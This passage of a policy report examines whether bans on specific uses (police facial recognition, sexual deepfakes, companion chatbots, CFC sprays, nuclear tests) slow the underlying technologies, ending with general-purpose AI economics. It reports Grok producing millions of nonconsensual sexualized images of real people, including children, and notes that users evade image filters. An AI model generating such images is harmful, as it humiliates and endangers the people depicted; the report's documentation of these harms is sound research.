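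The main weakness is that the firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the other firms, on average $35 million against $20 million. However, their software output had not been growing faster before the contract. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues allowed for the firms' earlier productivity, the size of the contract and the wealth of the area, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai or contracts in a firm's home province.

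The method for sorting the software may also have introduced error, since it identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time in tests against human labels. If it counted some government products as commercial, the estimate would be too high. But the result barely changed when Beraja and colleagues counted only products that the network classified with greater confidence.

A ban on police use would take away the contract as well as the additional data, so the loss could exceed 1.9 products per firm. Output rose after both kinds of contract, but part of the increase may be due to which firms win contracts and when.

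However, the study compared firms that all had police contracts, measuring what happened when some received more data than others, so it did not test a ban. It also can't show how much the whole industry gained, because some of the extra products may have taken customers from other firms. Beraja and colleagues mention that giving data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market. A ban would remove the selected companies' advantage, which might partly make up for the lost data. Only about 1,100 firms in the industry had won any government contract, so most were developing software without one.

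The Chinese result probably applies only weakly to the American bans. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. American and European developers have mostly trained on photographs from the internet, and Google and Meta have used pictures their users uploaded and labelled. Few American cities are likely to have offered vendors anything comparable to a Chinese surveillance network. But at least one city considered giving private companies millions of jail photographs in return for free use of their software, according to The Marshall Project. A ban would prevent such exchanges, and enough bans could slow a vendor that depended on them.

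### What the bans were meant to do

Most supporters of the city bans wanted to protect residents from a particular use of the technology and said little about slowing its development. Matt Cagle, a civil liberties lawyer who helped write San Francisco's law, pointed to China's use of facial recognition "to track and control populations". Phil Ting, who co-sponsored California's moratorium, feared constant surveillance and wrongful arrests. In Somerville, Massachusetts, the second city with a ban, councillor Ben Ewen-Campen wanted to stop police from adopting the technology before the public could discuss it. A ban can achieve these aims even if the software keeps improving at the same speed.

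Wrongful arrests are the most concrete harm. By March 2026, false matches had contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, and most of the victims were Black. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin after software matched him to a blurred picture of a man in a hood. They had no other evidence to support the match, and he spent 17 months in jail. Better software would reduce such errors, but it can't recover details that a bad picture doesn't contain. A ban prevents this kind of arrest without relying on officers to know when to distrust the software.

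Bans also do harm if they prevent police from solving crimes or finding victims. Police in New Delhi have used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that rules on data, training and permitted uses can usually deal with the risks without a ban. Virginia took this approach in 2022, allowing its police to use only software that scored at least 98% in NIST's tests across races and genders. Such a rule rewards vendors for accuracy, so it may encourage research on the component technology where a ban would not. Critics reply that the tests use much clearer photographs than police often have. No study seems to have compared wrongful arrests or solved crimes in similar cities with and without bans.

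Better accuracy does not resolve the fear of surveillance. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that no safeguards can make police use of facial recognition safe, and that people have reason to fear an accurate system that follows them everywhere. For those who share this view, continued progress makes a ban more valuable while it lasts and riskier to lift. In this form of overhang, a city that repeals its ban today can buy much better software than anything available in 2019, because developers could improve it without the city's permission.

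Bans can still give governments time to decide how to regulate a technology. The Virginia delegate James Leftwich called the state's 2021 restrictions a "timeout", and the legislature used it to write more detailed rules. California's ban on police using facial recognition with body cameras expired before legislators had agreed on any rules, so police could again use the two together without restriction.

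## Bans on sexual deepfakes and limits on companion chatbots

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings that show an identifiable person naked or in sexual acts without that person's consent. Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. Governments in the United States, Europe and China restricted one or both in 2025 and 2026. Many deepfakes and companions now come from general-purpose models, which developers train once and people use for many purposes, whereas facial recognition software does little except compare faces. The component technology is therefore the model, and nearly all of its value comes from uses that nobody wants to ban.

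### How one model serves permitted and banned uses

An image model is trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. A computer adds random noise to each picture and adjusts the model until it can remove the noise. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a plausible picture that fits a written description. To edit a photograph, it keeps some parts and invents others. If someone wants a stranger removed from a holiday photograph, the model fills the gap with a guess at what the stranger was blocking, such as sand or sea. It produces a fake nude in the same way, by replacing clothes with a guess at the body underneath. The model has no information about the victim's real body, but the face is real, and the result can look convincing.

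Earlier tools were more specialized. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a 2019 app that could not generate images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women. An effective ban then would have affected software with few other uses. That changed in 2023, when general-purpose models made a single photo enough to create a sexual deepfake, according to *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), an article in Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

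Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data doesn't reliably stop a model from producing them. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child sexual abuse material after such filtering. Models can combine what they learned from different pictures, and people can train a downloaded model further.

A companion chatbot needs even less special technology. The underlying model is usually one that could also answer questions or write code. A company adds instructions describing a character, which the model receives along with the user's messages. The company also stores facts from earlier conversations and supplies the relevant ones, so that the character seems to remember the user. Some companies also train the model further on conversations or add a voice. But deleting only the instructions and stored facts removes the character without changing the model.

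### Whom the deepfake laws bind

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act applies to people who publish the images and platforms that host them, but not to the companies that develop the models. Many American states have their own laws. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several criminalize creating the images without making clear whether the creator is the user, the app or the model's developer.

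British law also covers making the image. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban nudification tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The proposed offence would apply to companies that supply tools designed for this purpose, so it would not cover a general image editor. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour deadline for removing the images, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026).

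The European Union went further in July 2026, when it added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, one on systems that generate sexual deepfakes and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The legal text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids companies to supply a system whose purpose is to make such material. They also may not supply a system if using it foreseeably and reproducibly results in such material, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent that. Users break the law only if they use a system to make the forbidden material.

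The rule on foreseeable results goes beyond an application ban. A general image editor without safeguards is illegal to sell in the EU even if its customers only edit holiday photographs. This is close to a capability restriction, but it applies to the whole system rather than the model alone, so a company can comply by adding a filter without changing the model. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the legislators' reasons, says the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or edit images. Acceptable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking its output. They have to match the state of the art, so the requirement should become stricter as methods improve.

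Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were harder to fit into the law because developers can't filter requests on other people's computers. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final rules partly reflect this concern. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) explains that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version. This protects the original developer, but regulators must find many individuals instead of one company.

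### Grok and the regulators' response

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In December 2025, xAI began letting users ask Grok in a public reply to edit a photograph, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that before this, someone who wanted to humiliate a person with a fake image had to make it with one tool and publish it somewhere else. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

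Regulators reacted within weeks. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. X first limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

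These measures did not stop the abuse. Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. About 50,000 of them contained an image Grok had made, and in about 3% of those, Grok had sexualized a real person without consent. Almost a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The study has no figures from before the restrictions, so it can't show how much they helped.

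It also counts some images that the new EU prohibition would allow, because the prohibition applies only if an image reveals intimate parts or shows explicit acts. About 42% of the abusive conversations involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, but in others users asked for a sexualized outfit or swimwear.

The Grok scandal probably explains why the EU law covers general-purpose systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* (2026) reports that negotiators added the prohibition after the surge of Grok images. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the European Parliament voted on it on 16 June (Soares, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026). Small nudification sites had caused scandals for years, but a ban on dedicated tools alone would not have covered Grok, which drew the most attention.

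### What happened to traffic

Lawsuits, moderation and regulation have closed some nudification sites, but Lakatos and Mantzarlis found in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the trade as a whole adapted. In October 2025, ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits, 4% more than six months earlier. Over those six months, visits to one of the best-known services roughly doubled. If that service was among the ten, the other nine together probably lost visits, so some users may have switched sites.

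A year later, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most popular sites received over 38 million visits in a month. That looks like almost a fourfold increase, but the two lists may contain different sites. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* gives a total of 21 million monthly visits for the 31 sites in another study, which shows how much such figures depend on which sites are sampled.

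App stores have removed many nudification apps, but mostly after journalists or researchers found them. Ding and colleagues mention a count of 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and the companies removed dozens after press coverage. Payment blocks have had limited effects on other kinds of harmful content, because websites find new sources of income or accept cryptocurrency. Nobody seems to have measured how lawsuits, app removals and payment blocks each affected visits to nudification sites.

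*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the best study of a law's effect. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. Within a week, one of the largest websites for sharing sexual deepfakes shut down, saying that an important service provider had stopped serving it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated what would have happened without the two events by building a synthetic control for each forum from its other pornographic categories, much as Dugoua did for CFC substitutes.

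Deepfake activity showed no sustained fall on any of the three forums. It stayed at or above the estimate, with more posts and requests and, in some cases, more new contributors. This could mean that users of the closed website moved to the forums. However, activity on one forum began to rise before either event. AI tools were also improving, which would increase the number of deepfakes but not necessarily posts in the other categories. The study is therefore better evidence that the two events didn't suppress deepfake activity than that they moved it elsewhere.

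It is also weak evidence about the effect of enforcement. The data end more than seven months before platforms had to start removing images within 48 hours, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the forums were taking posts down. Passing the law evidently did not scare many contributors into stopping, but enforcing it might have a larger effect.

Open-weight models make enforcement harder. Cui and colleagues examined 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos from an anonymous forum in early 2026. One family of open models produced more than 42% of the images, and another open model produced 66.5% of the videos. Much of the production therefore needs no company's permission, and a new filter on a commercial chatbot would not affect it. Because the study is a single snapshot, it can't show whether bans pushed people towards open models.

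### The first days of the EU ban

On the morning the EU ban took effect, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy. The tenth, subject to Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites mostly relied on checkboxes and warnings asking users to confirm they had consent.

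Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The ban covers only identifiable people, so the test does not prove that the sites were breaking the law. Outsiders cannot easily check the sites' safeguards without using a real person's photograph.

A few days is too short a time to judge the ban. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, depending on the case. The fixed amount is roughly what the entire trade may earn in a year, which Indicator estimated at up to $36 million in 2025. Fines that large should deter any operator regulators can identify and penalize, but many sites are small and based outside the EU. Germany's regulator has received just over 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act.

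Regulators may achieve more by pressing the larger companies that nudification sites depend on. The European Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to go further and require payment companies, website hosts and domain registrars to check their customers.

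### Whether developers changed their models

The clearest changes have been to filters and company policies. Koever notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show people naked, but that users can get around these filters. After the scandal, X restricted what Grok would do with photographs of real people. No developer appears to have announced a change in training data or research plans because of the deepfake laws, and nobody appears to have studied whether such changes happened.

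The laws are unlikely to have reduced research through lost revenue. Even if the whole $36 million trade disappeared, all of its income had gone to the developers of general-purpose models, and those developers earned only $10 billion a year, they would lose less than 0.4% of their revenue. Under the formula in the opening section, research would then fall by at most about 0.5%. All three assumptions exaggerate the effect. Much of the money never reaches the developers, since at least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested sent photographs to what they labelled as an open-weight model, which a site can run without paying its developer.

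The threat of fines gives large developers a stronger reason to spend heavily on safeguards, since a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. No published figures show whether companies have increased this spending because of the ban. Some would have paid for filters anyway, because a scandal like Grok's can also drive customers away.

General progress in AI can also help people detect abusive images. Fontana and colleagues used a general-purpose open-weight model, along with human reviewers, to find the abusive images in their sample. A ban that slowed the development of such models might have made this detection harder. The EU ban seems to avoid that problem, because companies can keep improving their models as long as they prevent one kind of output.

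### The companion features that Chinese companies withdrew

China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companions, and companies would have needed separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

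Three of China's largest technology companies withdrew features before the deadline. AFP's *'Like my lover'* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao announced the suspension of their custom agents and companions. A custom agent is a version of the chatbot that follows a user's written instructions, which could make it a study aid or a romantic partner. The draft allowed companions for adults under certain conditions, so the companies may have withdrawn more than they had to. That would fit Sandberg's observation that businesses avoid legal uncertainty. The withdrawals also suggest that the rules did not immediately lead these companies to invest in safer companions, although they may be doing so before bringing the features back.

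No study appears to have measured whether the three companies' model releases slowed afterwards. Less than five months have passed, and a new model can take longer than that to develop. A large effect seems unlikely, because the companies removed features from their assistants but kept offering the assistants for other purposes. They may have lost some conversations they could have used for training, but their ordinary assistants still provide plenty.

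A useful test would compare the release dates and benchmark scores of these companies' models with those of models from Chinese developers that never offered companion chatbots. It would need to cover at least a year before and a year after July 2026, and to account for other influences on Chinese developers, such as their access to advanced chips.

The effect could be much larger for a start-up that trains its own models and depends on companion chatbots for income. If companions brought in a third of its revenue and it lost all of that income, the lost-revenue formula would predict a fall in research of about 8% to 50%. The company could reduce the loss by selling companions abroad or using its models for something else.

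### American limits for minors

American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots instead of banning them. A New York law in force since November 2025 covers users of all ages. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors. Companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Because these protections apply only to users a company knows are minors, the law by itself gives companies little reason to find out users' ages.

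California's legislature also passed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. This would have been a capability restriction for one group of users. Few companies could have been sure of meeting the standard, because a general-purpose model can produce such a wide range of text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all.

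Lawsuits have led to some of the largest changes. Character.AI, an American company whose users can talk to invented characters, faced several suits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children. In November 2025 it stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with the characters. It also introduced age checks and promised to fund a non-profit laboratory to study the safety of AI entertainment. This restriction came with money for safeguards, but the company acted before California's law took effect and kept offering its characters to adults.

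## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Restriction | Effect on the banned use | Effect on the components | Where money and people went | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC spray cans | One use of CFCs in the United States, 1978; CFCs themselves under a treaty, from 1989 | American sprays used about 95% less | Other uses of CFCs kept growing until the treaty | To cheap propellants after the ban; to research on substitutes around the time of the treaty | Good for the treaty, weak for the ban |
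| Embryonic stem cells | US federal money for work on new cell lines, 2001–2009 | The American share of work on new lines fell, then recovered | American research lagged at first, then caught up | To older lines, private and state funders, and other countries | Moderate; studies disagree on the early loss |
| Edited embryos | Pregnancies, in most countries with a policy | Three known births | Editing tools and treatments for patients advanced fast | Mostly to treatments for patients | Weak; no earlier period to compare with |
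| Nuclear tests | Tests above ground from 1963; nearly all explosions after 1996 | Ten confirmed tests since 1996 | The fastest computers came perhaps a year early; new weapons stay close to tested designs | To underground tests, then to simulation | Strong on test counts, weak on weapons design |
| Biological weapons | The weapons, from 1975 | The United States had already stopped; the Soviet Union expanded in secret | Biotechnology grew throughout | To defence in the United States; to secret weapons work in the Soviet Union | Weak; closed archives and no earlier period |
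| Facial recognition | Mainly police use, from 2019 | Rare in San Francisco, growing elsewhere | Error rates kept falling | To other vendors and agencies | Good on accuracy, weak on research |
| Sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots | Fake sexual images of real people; some companion features, from 2025 | Deepfake sites stayed busy; some companies withdrew companions | No known change to the underlying models | To filters and probably to other sites | Weak; most rules are too recent |

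### Delayed uses, slower components and redirected research

The restrictions limited the banned use more often than they slowed the development of its component technologies. Spray cans, nuclear explosions, edited babies and police searches in San Francisco all became or stayed rarer than they probably would have been. Only the stem cell studies measured a slowdown in the wider field, and it faded within a few years. Weapons designers may have lost something too, but it is hard to tell how much because their work is secret.

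A ban that ends a use does not always redirect research. The spray-can ban and the nuclear test bans both ended a use, but the spray-can ban apparently set off little research, while the test bans moved billions of dollars into simulation.

People who mix up these outcomes can misjudge a ban. San Francisco mostly wanted to keep the police from using facial recognition, so progress in the software does not mean that the city's ban failed. Conversely, a drop in papers on a restricted subject does not mean that science has slowed. American scientists lost ground in making new stem cell lines while they gained ground in work on existing ones, so counting either kind of paper alone would have been misleading.

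### Five explanations for the differences

Seven cases are too few to test five explanations properly, especially because some of the conditions occur together. Nuclear explosions, for example, are both easy to distinguish from permitted work and easy to detect, so that case can't show which matters more. The cases can still show when an explanation is too simple.

**Share of revenue or data.** A ban should slow the components more if the banned use brings in more of the technology's income or data. Facial recognition fits this best, because the cities with bans probably accounted for about 1% of American sales and the software kept improving. But the share was also tiny for edited embryos, deepfakes and biological weapons, so these four cases together show only that small losses do little damage. CFC spray cans fit worst, because they accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption,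 yet sales for other uses kept growing. CFCs were a mature product by then, and producers could keep making coolant without the income from sprays. Losing a main market could do much more harm to a young technology that still needs expensive research, but none of the seven cases tests that.

The cases differ in how easily the banned use can be separated from permitted ones. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is the easiest to separate, because no laboratory research requires that step. The Biological Weapons Convention had to distinguish uses by their purpose, and the Soviet Union hid weapons work among medicines and vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handles the same problem by sorting chemicals into three classes according to how much use they have outside weapons, with different disclosure rules for each, as *Restricting dangerous research* explains. Facial recognition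 is the hardest to separate, since a police search and a phone lock rely on much the same software. San Francisco's ban kept searches rare anyway because it applied to a few agencies that everyone could identify. Singling out the user may therefore matter as much as singling out the technique. Lawmakers lack that advantage with deepfakes, which anonymous people can make at home.

The CFC case best fits the idea that a rule changes a technology's development when it restricts an input. Patents on substitutes rose when the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals themselves, but not after the spray-can ban. The stem cell limits fit worst because they restricted money, which every laboratory needs, but donors and state governments eventually supplied it instead. A rule on an input probably has a lasting effect only if nobody else can provide that input. The Montreal Protocol came close to meeting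 this condition by covering the main producers and restricting trade with countries outside the treaty.

The bans differ in how many countries joined and whether compliance could be checked. These differences best explain the record on nuclear tests, because sensors detect most explosions and the countries that tested after 1996 had not signed the treaty. Membership alone explains much less, since the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention while belonging to it. Voluntary agreements have the same weakness. *Restricting dangerous research* recounts that when American scientists called for a pause in some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, Soviet scientists carried on. The ban on edited embryos fits this explanation worst, because it has held fairly well without a treaty or inspectors, and almost a third of the countries surveyed have no clear prohibition. Few people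 have the skills and facilities to break it, and most of those who do consider the procedure unsafe.

The availability of a substitute best explains what happened with spray cans. Manufacturers had other cheap propellants, so they switched quickly and had little reason to pay for research. It explains biological weapons least well, because both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons to rely on instead, yet they responded differently. The United States decided it did not need biological weapons as well, while the Soviet Union built more of them. A substitute evidently makes a use easier to give up only for people who want just one way of doing the job.

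### Wider surveys of bans and restraint

These seven cases are not a random sample, and a different seven might have given a different impression. Larger collections exist, but their compilers reached nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they were looking for different things.

In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, the writer Kevin Kelly describes searching the last thousand years for official bans on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group. Kelly found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, including China's ban on ocean-going ships under the Ming dynasty, but more recent bans were much shorter. Kelly concludes that a ban can only postpone a technology, because what one place forbids will thrive in another.

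The evidence that bans have become shorter is seriously flawed because Kelly's chart of their duration includes only bans that have ended. A ban from 1600 could appear on it after lasting three centuries, but a ban from the 1970s can appear only if it was short. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, would not appear. The chart would therefore slope downwards even if bans lasted as long as ever. Kelly also acknowledges that it is much harder to say whether bans worked while they were in force.

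Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a list of technologies that people delayed, decided against or abandoned. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) presents some of these examples. By his count, the list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need closer study. It includes nuclear weapons programmes. Governments started or considered 31 to 38 of these and abandoned most of them. The list also includes mechanized sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If that account is right, legal uncertainty can hold back a technology even without a ban.

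Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. Failures of arms control are memorable, while a weapon nobody built may survive only as a footnote, and historians may assume it would never have worked. That bias is real, but a list like this can also make the opposite error by counting impractical technologies as ones people chose to give up. For instance, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a public that found petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. The basic facts can also be uncertain. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, while Maas describes a ban of 250 years.

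AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has examined fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody gave up a valuable technology because it might harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose promising ones. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations, which cover geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The project has yet to investigate other cases, including CFCs and human genetic engineering. Because it selects cases in which restraint occurred, it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens.

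Contrary to the pattern in the table, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that limiting a technology's use can slow its development. The cost of building nuclear plants at first seems to have fallen by a constant fraction each time capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. Power plants were the main market for commercial reactors, whereas police are only one of many customers for facial recognition. Nuclear power therefore looks like the missing case of a developing technology that lost much of its main market, and it supports the revenue explanation better than spray cans do.

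### Whether progress jumps when a ban ends

A common argument against temporary bans is that they could create an overhang, where a sudden advance after the ban leaves society less time to adapt than if there had been no ban. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for precedents in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time. Together, these sources provided several hundred graphs.

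AI Impacts looked for technologies whose steady progress stopped for an outside reason and then caught up with the old trend because the inputs had improved. It found no full match. The closest was the land speed record, which stood still from 1939 to 1947 and barely moved until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Once a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, then stopped rising without quite returning to the old trend. Optical cables showed a similar pause and catch-up, but the pause came from a technical problem that required three simultaneous design changes.

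Readers commenting on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as another example. The treaty limited warships until 1936, and the United States then built an enormous fleet during the Second World War. The post's author found that the available data on fleet sizes were not accurate even to within a factor of two. The war also explains the shipbuilding better than stored-up progress does.

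AI Impacts concludes that progress after a pause would probably resume at a similar or slower rate. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and students may avoid a field that could be banned again. The technology's inputs may also improve more slowly if the ban removes one of their main customers.

Very few of the several hundred graphs seem to contain a pause imposed from outside while the inputs kept improving, so the search is less reassuring than its size might suggest. If there were only three such pauses, one partial match would be a fairly high rate. Application bans may also be more prone to overhang than the average case, because other customers can still buy the components. AI Impacts similarly notes that record-breaking cars were too small a part of the jet engine market for their absence to slow the engines' development. San Francisco was also too small a part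 of the facial recognition market for its ban to slow the technology, and the same is probably true of pregnancies and gene editing.

Some bans are replaced by rules. According to AI Impacts, strict guidelines replaced the 1974 pause in genetic engineering experiments a year later. New Orleans and Virginia also replaced their bans on facial recognition with rules, though police in New Orleans made little use of the software at first, despite years of progress in it. California's moratorium ended without a replacement. Temporary bans can also last longer than planned before they end. *Restricting dangerous research* describes how scientists paused certain bird flu experiments for 60 days in January 2012, then kept the pause going for about a year.

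Geoengineering suggests that scientists' interest in a field can return quickly once a restriction has gone. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold in two years, according to AI Impacts. That number started low, and the rise reflected more research rather than a greater ability to change the climate.

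AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* offers two simple models of what follows a pause in AI development. After a five-year pause, a developer might catch up with where it would have been, or it might resume at the old rate and remain five years behind. The actual outcome could lie between the two. The paper adds that the difference matters only if developers evade the limit or governments suddenly lift it.

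Computing power may determine which model is more accurate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model of AI progress to derive that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete grows in proportion to computing power. If so, developers that kept adding computers during a ban would be better able to catch up than those whose computing power had stopped growing. However, the model excludes the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself through better software alone.

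### Heninger's argument that one industry can stop while others advance

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case studies, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that heavy regulation has often stopped progress in one field while the rest of society carried on much as before. Heninger disagrees with critics who argue that a long pause in AI would require a worldwide police state or leave humanity unable to deal with other disasters.

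Nuclear power is the main example. In 1973 the American government expected it to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor that began construction in the United States between 1978 and 2013 has entered service. Research seems to have slowed elsewhere too. China's experimental molten salt reactor follows a design that Americans tested in the 1960s, and its pebble-bed reactor follows a German one that started up in 1967. The American economy still grew, and other industries kept innovating.

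Heninger also doubts that regulation simply drives innovation abroad. Most new work in an industry comes from a few cities with the right mix of skills, money and institutions, and other countries can't easily recreate that mix. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so governments should find it easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread. The stem cell case partly conflicts with this, because other countries increased their share of work on new cell lines when American scientists held back. But those countries already had capable laboratories.

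Heninger's argument supports strict regulation of a whole industry better than it supports application bans. American rules made nuclear power plants in general more expensive to build, whereas an application ban leaves a technology's other uses lawful. Heninger also cites test bans, biological weapons and edited embryos, but the component technologies in all three cases continued to advance. These examples also aren't independent of the seven cases, so neither set can confirm the other.

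In comments on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, one reader objects that Heninger leaves out failed restrictions, such as those on alcohol, illegal drugs and online piracy. All of these are easier to produce or do in secret than nuclear power. Heninger could also have discussed the failure to restrict cryptography. The United States classified it as a munition in 1954, but academics published powerful new methods in the 1970s, and a programmer later released encryption software free on the internet. By 2000, after pressure from companies and defeats in court, the government had dropped most of its export restrictions on such software. Heninger accepts that software is easy to transmit and that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, but notes that advanced AI also depends on expensive chips from a few suppliers, which governments can regulate.

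Another reader points out that a reactor takes six to eight years to build and longer to pay for itself, while an AI company can train and sell a system within a year, so voters and investors would notice much sooner what they were giving up. A reply in the same discussion suggests that most governments expect AI to add perhaps one percentage point to annual growth, comparable to the gains from technologies that countries have rejected before. If governments come to expect much more than that, nuclear power will be a poorer guide to what they are willing to give up.

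## Whether bans on uses can steer general-purpose AI

A ban on one use of general-purpose AI would rarely take away as much of the market as reactor builders lost in the 1970s, because income from many uses pays for training the model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion from a hundred equally valuable uses. If a government bans one of them, the model still earns $2.97 billion, so the developer would train it anyway. Bans would have to remove more than two thirds of the revenue before training lost money. The developer might still spend a little less on the next model, and the lost-revenue formula in the opening section gives a rough estimate of the reduction.

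Banning one use of a general-purpose model does little to redirect research. Engineers who worked on the banned product can move to another product that runs on the same model, and any improvements they make to the model still benefit every use. The company can usually comply just by adding a filter that blocks the banned use, whereas CFC producers had to develop different chemicals once a treaty restricted the old ones.

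### What one use is worth to a developer

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published enough figures to apply the formula to a large use. Its revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcement that revenue from Claude Code, its programming assistant, was running at over $2.5 billion a year. That is about 18% of the total. Coding as a whole probably brought in more, because this figure covers only one product and other companies build their own coding tools on Claude.

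AI coding shows how much a ban on one very popular use could matter, though nobody is seriously proposing to ban it. If Anthropic lost the whole 18% and replaced none of it, the formula would predict a 4.5% to 27% fall in research. If other sales made up half the loss, the predicted fall would be about 2% to 13%.

Even the larger loss, 18% of revenue, would be hard to notice in a company growing this fast. By May, Anthropic's revenue was running at over $47 billion a year (Anthropic, 2026). At the rate it was growing then, the company would recover the lost revenue in about two weeks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that growth then slowed to 45% over the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, recovery would take about seven weeks. Both calculations assume that the remaining uses would grow as fast as the whole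 company did when coding was included, which probably makes the estimates too short.

Other uses are probably much smaller. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that users of Claude's business subscription who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. That spending covers research, writing and many other office tasks. A ban would affect only one of them, so the predicted fall in AI research would be tiny.

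Current sales also matter less to AI companies than they did to DuPont. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so it could keep paying for research after losing a product. A ban would do more harm by lowering the returns investors expect. If investors saw the ban as the first of many, they might cut their funding by much more than the banned use was worth.

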